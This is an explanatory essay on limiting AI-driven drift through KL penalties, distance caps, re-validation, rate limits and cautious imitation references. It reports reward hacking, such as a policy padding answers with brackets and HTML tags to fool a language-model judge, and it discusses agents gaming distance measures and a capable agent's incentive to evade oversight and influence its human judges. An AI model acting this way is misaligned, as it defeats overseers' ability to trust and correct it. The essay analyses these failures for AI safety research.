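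This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. Earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left people with other work to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will differ because it can compete across nearly all cognitive work. The software company is a small example of the pressure they describe. Its engineers never lost the power to review code, but as the volume grew, the company kept pace by routing work around them.

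A rate limit based on verdicts might still allow humans to lose influence step by step, because people can easily judge a proposal to automate one office or one stage of code review, and they may clearly approve of each. The overseer therefore has to treat the loss of human influence as a change that needs its own verdict. The overseer can test for this loss by ordering a temporary slowdown while the margin is still large and seeing whether the organizations that run the AI systems can and do comply.

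## What each limit costs in capability

An agent that never acts causes no drift, but it also does nothing useful. A limit has to still allow the work that people want done, and every scheme described so far restricts that work to some extent.

The drawbacks of a limit fall into four groups: forgone reward, delay, human labor and unexplored options. Suppose an AI system designs drugs under a limit on how far medicine may move from present practice. Forgone reward is the benefit of a drug that the system has found but may not make. Delay is the time patients wait while people check a permitted drug, and human labor is the work of checking it. The limit may also keep the system from exploring a whole class of compounds, so nobody learns whether any of them are good. Unexplored options are the hardest drawback to measure, because a tally of forgone reward can include only options that someone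 has scored.

Reducing one drawback often worsens another. For example, with periodic re-validation, checking less often saves labor but requires a wider safety margin. Suppose again that each step covers at most 0.01 and the settled region ends at 1. Each check takes 20 hours of human work and pauses the agent for the time it would need to take 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Permitted distance | Time spent waiting | Human work per 1,000 steps |
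|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 67% | 2,000 hours |
| 50 | 0.50 | 29% | 400 hours |
| 90 | 0.10 | 18% | about 220 hours |

If the agent keeps working during the checks instead, it loses no time, but the distance it is allowed to drift shrinks by another 0.20. With checks every 90 steps, that reduces the allowed distance to zero.

More labor doesn't always improve safety. In his *Goodhart* post, Steiner imagines trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of trash they bring, so the dolphins learn to tear the trash into smaller pieces. The trainers can solve this by inspecting the whole pool before giving the reward. Steiner thinks such labor-intensive supervision works, though slowly, while people understand what the AI is doing, and fails dramatically once they don't. He mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball but ended up rewarding it for putting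 its hand between the ball and the camera.

### A KL penalty on GSM8K

Ackermann and colleagues measured reward forgone on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with and without a KL penalty for diverging from the initial model. In half of the runs, a program compared each answer with the correct one. In the other half, a small language model that could see the correct answer rated each response from 1 to 5. Both scoring methods also gave some reward for following the required format. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

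| Source of the reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 7.9 points and barely affected the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than it started when trained without a penalty, but improved by 18 points when trained with one. Ackermann and colleagues saw a policy trained without a penalty add superfluous brackets and HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. A limit therefore mostly blocks improvement if the proxy is accurate, but it may be what makes training worthwhile if the policy can exploit the proxy.

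These models are very small by current standards. The researchers ran each setting only once for the larger one, so its half-point difference could be chance. The smaller model's gain with the judge is also about the size of the variation between its three runs. The researchers took the penalty weight from other experiments without tuning it, and a better weight might have reduced capability less. Their gradient penalty, which doesn't limit displacement, beat the KL penalty in all four comparisons, so it may be possible to prevent exploitation with less loss of capability than the KL penalty caused.

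A KL penalty limits capability gains when the proxy is good because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, it bounds how much a policy changes, not in which direction. Suppose a response starts with a probability of one in six and scores 1 point more than every alternative. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, training raises that probability to 35% with a penalty weight of 1, 92% with a weight of 0.25 and 99% with a weight of 0.16. The figures are the same whether the response is a correct solution or a string of brackets that the judge wrongly scores highly. With a weight of 1, the policy would avoid the brackets almost two thirds of the time, but it would miss the correct solution just as often.

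*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found a similar contrast between proxies in mathematics training, using GPT-4o as an independent check. A policy learned to get past one model-based verifier with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. The rule-based verifier showed no such instability. Rules can still direct effort to the wrong problems. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model without a penalty on MATH, a harder set of problems, its accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 fell from 15.2% to 14.3% in the hardest categories and rose from 87.0% to 87.9% in the easiest.

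### Why some developers dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system whose developers removed the KL penalty. They saw no need to keep the model close to its initial policy, since a model can move far from that policy as it learns to reason at length. They also used a rule-based reward because policies often exploit learned reward models. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers later dropped the penalty too, while Kimi K2's developers kept it.

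Dropping the penalty can also harm capability, though the harm may not show up on the task being trained. In *APO* (2025), a model without the penalty learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks at most stages, but it did worse on general benchmarks because it forgot earlier knowledge. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained without a penalty improved greatly at chat but got worse at mathematics. One of the KL-based methods in that comparison preserved much more of the mathematics, but all of them used at least 43% more training resources on both reported measures.

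The strength of the penalty also matters. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without a penalty easily collapsed, and a weight of 0.0001 prevented this. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a much larger weight of 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy, which it attributes to restricted exploration. This result comes closest to measuring the options never explored, but the paper measured only the loss of accuracy and inferred the cause.

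*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why no fixed penalty may be satisfactory. A strong penalty keeps the policy far from the best achievable reward, but a weak one can make training extremely slow. The paper constructs a case in which the initial model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary gradient training first drives that probability almost to zero, even as the average reward rises. The policy eventually recovers, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the best reward.

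In their theory, resetting the reference avoids this because each round can use a strong penalty and still make progress. The policy then gets close to the best reward in far fewer steps than with a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, list extra training steps as one drawback of resets, because their rounds had to be long.

The history of the KL penalty suggests that competition will push developers to remove any distance limit that lowers measured performance. A developer who removes the limit sees the gain in the next benchmark result, but notices the lost protection only when the proxy fails. This history is weak evidence about how developers would treat a limit on drift in the world, though. They introduced the KL penalty to make training work better, and many dropped it only where a program could check the answers, which is where it was least useful. They would be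 more likely to drop a limit that protects people outside the company, because the company would lose performance while others received most of the benefit.

### The schemes compared

The table lists these results with the capability losses from the other schemes. "Measured" means researchers observed the loss in an experiment or a historical record, and "argued" means it follows from reasoning or a worked example. For distance budgets, the measurements come from KL penalties, which discourage distance without capping it.

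| Scheme | Reward forgone | Delay | Human labor | Options never explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-validation | More as checks become rarer (argued) | Pauses for checks (argued) | Grows with the number of checks (argued) | Good states beyond a region that fails the check (argued) |
| Distance budgets | 0.5 to 7.9 points on GSM8K with a reliable reward (measured) | Slower learning (measured) | Setting and renewing the limit (argued) | Everything past the limit (argued) |
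| Hybrid baselines | From a gain of 16 points to a loss of 4, compared with a fixed penalty (measured, for resets alone) | More training steps in experiments (measured), fewer in theory (argued) | Approving each new reference (argued) | Everything past the limit set by the fixed term (argued) |
| Rate limits | Benefits lost during the wait (argued) | Months to decades per question (measured in past public decisions) | Deliberation on each new question (argued) | Anything people never settle (argued) |

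None of the entries for human labor are based on measurements. The training experiments mostly used programs or language models instead of human judges, so they leave out human labor, which could be the largest expense of limiting real-world drift.

### How the agent changes as the penalty weakens

A designer who penalizes distance has to choose how heavily. Suppose an agent runs a city's waterworks and its proxy reward is the amount of water delivered. It picks the plan with the highest value of

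reward − β × distance

and has four plans available:

| Plan | Proxy reward | Distance | Chosen when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | above 4 |
| Repair the leaks | 4 | 1 | between 1.5 and 4 |
| Replace the pumps | 7 | 3 | between 0.33 and 1.5 |
| Seize the city's power supply | 10 | 12 | below 0.33 |

With a strong penalty, the agent does nothing. As the penalty weight β falls, the agent switches to a more ambitious plan each time β drops below that plan's extra reward divided by its extra distance. The switches come at β = 4/1, 3/2 and 3/9. Below 3/9, the agent chooses the same plan as it would with no penalty.

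The agent first makes the changes that bring the most reward per unit of distance, so each further unit brings less reward than the one before. Even a tight limit, set slightly above zero, can therefore recover a large part of the benefit. In this example, a limit of a quarter of the pump plan's distance would be too tight for the leak repairs, which deliver 57% of the plan's reward for a third of its distance.

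The designer can search for a useful setting by starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the result is good enough. But the steps have to be small. If the designer starts at a weight of 30 and divides by ten each time, the system does nothing at 30, repairs leaks at 3, and seizes the power supply at 0.3. If the designer halves the weight each time instead, the system installs new pumps at about 0.94, and the designer can stop there. Smaller steps require more trials, and each trial takes time and needs a review.

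The designer can know that a safe setting of β exists without having a complete list of plans. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, any harmless plan that scores at least 0.4 is good enough, and one known harmless plan scores 0.7 at a distance of 1. Suppose also that every disaster is at least 10 away. If β is below 0.3, the known plan still has more than 0.4 after the penalty, so it beats every harmless plan that isn't good enough. If β is above 0.3/9, or about 0.033, it also beats every disaster, even one that scores 1. The agent therefore chooses an acceptable plan for any β between about 0.033 and 0.3, a ninefold range.

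If the nearest disaster were only 2 away, the range would vanish. The guarantee therefore depends on a measure that puts disasters much farther away than useful work, and the measures discussed earlier may not do that for every unsettled state. The ninefold range is also only a ratio, so the designer doesn't know where it lies and has to start with a setting strong enough to keep the agent idle.

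Unlike a penalty, a cap on distance doesn't affect how the agent ranks plans that stay within it. If the waterworks had another plan with a reward of 7.1 and a distance of 11, an agent with a cap of 11 would prefer it to replacing the pumps, moving nearly four times as far for a gain of 0.1. No penalty weight would make the agent choose that plan, so a cap works better with a small penalty on distances below it.

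### When every option is unfamiliar

A commenter on Steiner's post objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and especially because people want AI to invent new technologies. If so, a limit tight enough to exclude unfamiliar states also excludes the cures and machines people built the system to invent. Steiner says that avoiding large effects can be a serious drawback for anyone who wants to "make renovations to the galaxy".

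This objection is decisive against a tight cap on every kind of change. It is weaker against a limit on unsettled states, because some unfamiliar things, such as a vaccine against a new disease, are easy to judge. In the same exchange, Steiner was most worried about strange situations chosen because they distort people's evaluations, and the commenter agreed that these are a serious problem. Optimizers tend to find such situations, but ordinary invention doesn't have to lead to them.

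An overseer can therefore set limits by domain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that in language model training, different domains benefited from different strengths of KL penalty, and mathematics sometimes did better with a weak penalty or none. For drift in the world, suppose a vaccine program would move laboratory technique by 5 units and social relations by 0.1. A single cap of 1 would forbid the program, but separate caps of 10 for technique and 0.5 for social relations would allow it and still block a plan to breed willing servants.

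But changes in one domain can affect others. The contraceptive pill was a medical product, and it changed marriage and work. An overseer would have to estimate a technology's effects on social life before approving it, then measure them as it spread. This would be necessary even in a domain with a reliable proxy. A program can check whether a molecule binds to its target, but not whether people want the society that cheap access to the molecule would produce.

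The overseer can also loosen a limit after review. People might allow a new technology in one town, judge the results and then raise the cap for the rest of the country. This recovers some of the reward lost to the limit, but adds delay and labor. The trade is worthwhile if the trial is reversible and the town's experience is a fair guide to what would happen elsewhere. This approach works poorly for technologies that matter only at full scale or can't be withdrawn.

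Neither reply helps much when the benefit and the unsettled change are the same thing. Someone who wants mind uploading in order to live longer can't have it under a limit that excludes uploads, and dividing the limit by domain can't separate the longer life from the upload. Until people decide about such a technology, they go without all of its benefits, including those they would have endorsed.

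## Whether the limits hold against a capable optimizer

A limit on distance controls how far an optimizer may move the world, but not how bad the worst state within that distance can be. A weak optimizer may never find that state, but a stronger one searches more of the permitted states and is more likely to find it. Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans within the limit is harmful but scores higher on the proxy than any harmless plan. An optimizer that samples plans at random and picks the one with the highest score will choose a harmful plan if its sample contains one.

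| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Every row has the same limit. A developer who ran the weakest optimizer a hundred times would probably see nothing wrong, but the strongest would almost certainly do harm on its first run.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this is a general problem for agents that pursue a fixed objective based on outcomes. They imagine a humanoid robot that, with an untrained control network, falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward would do everything in its power to get it, and might leave a world that looks nothing like ours. They prove that, under certain conditions, simple or random behavior is safe while a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, unless the designer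 supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. A distance limit could restrict capability in this way, but a limit that suits one agent may be too loose for a stronger one.

### Heavy-tailed errors

We can calculate how much proxy reward a policy can gain within a KL limit. This amount depends on how often extreme rewards occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. Financial returns are an example.

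*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL limit does not bound the average reward if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed. However high the target for average reward and however small the KL limit, some policy exceeds the target within the limit.

The proof starts with a high threshold *t*, which the reference policy's reward exceeds with probability *q*. A new policy raises this probability to *c*/*t* and leaves all other proportions unchanged. Since the extra replies all score above *t*, the average reward rises by about *c* or more. The KL divergence is at most about

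(*c*/*t*) × ln( 1/*q* )

With a heavy tail, ln(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The gain doesn't shrink, and *c* can be any number.

For example, if the reference's reward exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ and *c* is 10, the average reward rises by about 15 at every threshold in the table.

| Threshold | Reference's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | KL divergence |
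|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 nats |

At the highest threshold, setting *c* to 1,000 would raise the average by about 1,500 for only 0.004 nats.

This gain can include almost no true value. If the proxy reward is true value plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, a divergence near zero keeps average true value close to the reference's. The result also applies to language models because the model's choices fully determine the reply and the reward depends only on the finished text.

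The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that, with a constant penalty weight, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could still raise true value. It expects worse results from a cap on divergence. An agent can use the divergence it is allowed to improve its ordinary replies, exploit an error more often, or exploit a more extreme one. Once the proxy reward is very large, the agent gives up the least reward by letting the quality of its ordinary replies fall.

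Other methods of optimization have the same weakness. Suppose an agent picks at random among all outputs that score above some threshold on a proxy. If the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually yields outputs no better than average.

### Light tails, bounded rewards and later replies

Light tails prevent this particular failure. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of *d* nats can raise their average by at most √(2*d*). The 0.0024 nats in the second row of the table would then allow a gain of 0.07 instead of 15. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the limit is √(*d*/2), which is about 0.035 for the same divergence.

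*Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit when true value and error are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

The proxy's error must be independent of true quality here. In one of the paper's examples, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses whose quality is above 1 or below −1, but has a random error with standard deviation 2 for those in between. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. But because they are more spread out than quality, nearly all the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors. However strictly an optimizer selects for a high score, the average quality of its selections won't rise much above 1.

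*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. A KL-penalized policy favors responses that score high on either part. In one simple example, training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability before training.

The available measurements suggest that dependence between quality and error may matter more in practice than heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores, though they covered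 only a tiny part of all possible text. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have diverged by over 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. Gao and colleagues had still seen quality fall under optimization, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors in their reward models depended on quality.

A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this may introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

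Later theoretical work has closed only part of the gap. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect reward model. The proofs assume light-tailed noise, and the paper leaves heavy tails for future work.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. It comes in different orders, and order 1 is KL divergence itself. For order 2, the formula is

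D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ ( P(*x*)² / Q(*x*) )

In the example above, this gives 11.5 nats at a threshold of 1,000, 16.1 at 100,000 and 20.7 at 10 million. Rarer and more extreme rewards now take more divergence to exploit, whereas under KL they took less.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the gain in average reward finite for a large family of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as the 1/*x*³ in the example. Their bound doesn't fall to zero as the limit tightens. It also covers only the proxy reward, so a policy can satisfy the bound without gaining any true value.

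They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. Because the researchers made the tails heavy on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how common heavy tails are.

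### When the reference is an imitation

A KL limit also depends on the reference policy, which is usually a model that imitates people. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent can exploit an idealized imitator after an unprecedented event. The proof depends on how the imitator weighs the programs that might describe a trusted person's behavior.

The imitator halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. If Δ extra bits can make any program switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy when a certain event happens, each modified program starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of its original. The two make identical predictions until the event, so earlier data can't change that ratio. When the event happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight predicts the reward-maximizing policy. An agent that follows this policy diverges from the imitator by at most Δ × ln 2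 nats, however long it continues.

If Δ is 100, for example, the total is about 69 nats. Over a million later actions, that averages 0.00007 nats per action, compared with 0.005 per toss for the slightly biased coin described earlier. A weak agent is under the same limit but can't find the policy that exploits it.

Changing the distance measure can make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent with a cap on this distance makes an action more likely only if it is the best possible action for the proxy, even if the reference is the trusted person and not an imitation.

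Their experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model served as both the student and the reference. After each student reply, a separate model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended at 256 tokens (word fragments). Because a constant penalty was hard to tune, the researchers built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget per episode, and gradually raised that budget to 10 or 20 nats.

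With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages, which led to empty replies and a neutral reward of 0.5. It used most of the budget in the first few messages. After that, the reference model was also likely to send empty messages, so continuing required little further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts:

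| Comparison | Preferred transcript | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 10-nat agent | Original model | 84.7% |
| Original model and 20-nat agent | Original model | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent | 82.3% |

Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. An overseer who watched only the average would have seen an apparent improvement.

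Ten nats of divergence from its reference is enough for a policy to always do something the reference does in about one of 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that imitated them.

The evidence for the full theorem is limited. The experiment had three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and the researchers discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little. Silence is a simple policy, but its simplicity has nothing to do with the reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model and the training were too weak to show the exact failure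 they proved.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Their alternative is a reference that never overestimates what the trusted person would do. It keeps a set of plausible models of that person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models remain plausible:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
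| Model 3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cautious reference | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |

The imitator can't take action C, because one plausible model predicts that the person never would. The probabilities of the other actions add up to 0.85, and the imitator asks the person for help the other 15% of the time. Cohen and colleagues summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary imitator, by contrast, rules out only what it knows the person would never do.

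If the correct model of the person is in the set, the cautious reference never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within a KL limit of the reference is also within that limit of the person. The designer can make the correct model as likely as they want to stay in the set by also keeping less probable models. The imitator also asks for help less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite.

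Nobody knows how to calculate this reference for a realistic system. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out a plausible model. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could keep the agent from reaching its full ability. New situations pose a further problem for limiting drift in the world, because they trigger the most requests for help and people may have no clear verdict on them.

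### Agents that respect precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a similar idea to models of the world. Its agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover a share β of its total belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. The agent lets a mentor choose the next action when it estimates that the mentor might earn much more reward, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

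With enough pessimism, this agent is unlikely to cause any event that has never happened before. The probability that it never does so is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world and *c* is a constant that depends on the event. If *c* × *w* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999.

The proof uses a world model that matches reality until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before the event can count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always includes it among the models it considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero. Untested possibilities therefore make this agent more careful, whereas they gave the KL-limited agent more freedom.

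The designers don't need to describe the event or even recognize it. If they had a computable measure of displacement, crossing the edge of the settled region would count as an unprecedented event, and the guarantee would cover it no matter how many small steps led there. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

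High pessimism also prevents the agent from doing useful things that have never been done before. The constant *c* tends to be larger for events with simple descriptions, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a complicated disaster will also avoid many simpler, harmless new events. It could wait for the mentor to do something new, but then progress would depend on the mentor.

Respect for precedent doesn't keep the agent close to its mentor either. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads earns 1 and tails earns ½. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β, so an observer who wonders whether the choices are fair will eventually become 99% certain that they aren't. That certainty is an unprecedented event, which a very pessimistic agent will almost never bring about with its own action.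 The two results imply that the last choice before the observer becomes certain will usually be the mentor's. Similarly, an agent could cause most of the world's movement towards the edge of the settled region, and a person's ordinary action could then take it across.

The guarantee also requires the true world model to be among those the agent considers. In general, the agent would take too much computation to build.

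### The measure becomes a target

A limit gives the agent a reason to reduce the measured distance, whether or not the actual departure shrinks too. This can cause trouble even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose 1,000 plans would each move the world by 1.5, beyond a cap of 1, and each measurement of distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 6 of the plans would appear to stay within the cap, so a check of one random plan would have a 99.4% chance of rejecting it. But an optimizer that searched all 1,000 for plans that pass the check would almost certainly find some.

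Systematic gaps in the measure cause a similar problem. An optimizer doesn't avoid changes the measure leaves out, so its highest-scoring plans may rely heavily on them. Measuring more features leaves fewer gaps, but a more capable optimizer can find smaller ones.

### Baselines that depend on the agent

All three common baselines can create time-inconsistent incentives, where an agent would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. Attainable utility counts even goals that the agent does not intend to pursue, so the agent may have a reason to give up options it would never use, just to lower its later penalties. The result is sometimes harmless or even useful, for example when an agent gains only the narrow ability it needs for its task. In other cases, the penalty falls but the outcome is no safer.

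The stepwise inaction baseline can also fail when another agent is making the changes. Skipping the penalized agent's last action may then make no difference, so the penalty can fall to zero while the world keeps changing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that the ordinary inaction baseline avoids this problem when the distance measure doesn't refer to the agent's own abilities. That baseline is fixed, and a change in air pressure counts the same whoever caused it.

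A commenter under that post replied that inaction rollouts would capture some of the other agent's future effects, especially if designers chose suitable auxiliary goals. The answer was that a single penalty at the start might still be smaller than the penalties for useful, safe work. Designers can't make the penalty arbitrarily strict because it has to permit that work. The exchange did not settle the disagreement.

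### Influence over the judges

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably recognize an incentive to escape oversight and interfere with how people determine its reward. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent's available actions allow such interference. A re-anchoring scheme adds human decisions that the agent might benefit from influencing, such as whether a state is settled, whether a check has passed and whether to renew a budget.

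A weak agent might influence these decisions only by accident, for example if people gradually adopt its way of describing a problem. A more capable one could predict which descriptions lead to approval. The overseer would then be unable to tell whether agreement was evidence of a good outcome or an effect of the agent's influence, as with validators whose preferences have changed.

### What would make a bound independent of skill

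A bound on drift would hold however capable the optimizer was if it met three conditions:

- It gives a worst-case guarantee, which covers every policy within the limit, including the one a perfect optimizer would choose.
- The agent can't affect the measure or the reference.
- Every state in the permitted region is settled.

Better search could then only lead to other settled states. Some of these might be terrible, such as a famine, but people could recognize that.

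Some limits have worst-case guarantees. A quantilizer's bound on expected harm applies to any policy that makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base policy, and a cap on displacement covers every route an agent might take. The condition on settled states is harder to verify. If people examine 3,000 states chosen at random from the permitted region and have a clear verdict on all of them, they can be 95% confident that at most about one state in 1,000 is unsettled. This is reassuring if the agent moves at random, but an optimizer may seek out an unsettled state if that state scores highest on the proxy.

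| Scheme | Worst-case guarantee | Measure and reference beyond the agent's influence | Settled throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline penalties | No, since enough reward outweighs any finite penalty | Possible with a fixed baseline, not with a moving one | No, since a penalty sets no boundary |
| Periodic re-validation | On distance, if the step limit holds | Possible for stored records, difficult for human validators | Only if people have mapped the region |
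| Budgets and tripwires | On distance, if the agent stops in time | Possible if measurement is independent of the agent | Only if people have mapped the region |
| Rate limits | Only if nothing can outrun the limit | Difficult, since the reference consists of new verdicts | As far as those verdicts are sound |

Baseline penalties hold up worst against a capable optimizer. The hybrid scheme's limit of *r*/α grows with the reward advantage *r*, which can be arbitrarily large if the reward error is heavy-tailed, so the limit does not guarantee a fixed bound on drift. A fixed record of the initial state can be stored where the agent can't alter it, but a forecast of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing is safe from its influence only if someone else makes it from independent information.

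Periodic re-validation can guarantee a maximum displacement because its safety margin is sized for an agent that heads straight for the edge of the allowed region. The guarantee fails if one action can have a larger effect than the step limit allows, perhaps after a delay. A more capable agent will probably have more such actions available, so an overseer can't rely on a step limit that held for a weaker one.

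A tripwire has an equivalent weakness in its margin for stopping, because a more capable agent can change more before it stops. A distance cap can also leave unsettled states, such as a world with willing slaves, inside the boundary. An overseer could permit only states that people have examined individually. That would satisfy the condition on settled states, but it would exclude almost everything the agent might discover.

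Rate limits come closest to keeping the region settled, because the region grows only when people reach a verdict. But the scheme then depends on verdicts people reach while the agent is already changing the world. The agent couldn't influence verdicts recorded before it started, but if the overseer accepted only those, the region could never grow and the rate limit would become a tripwire.
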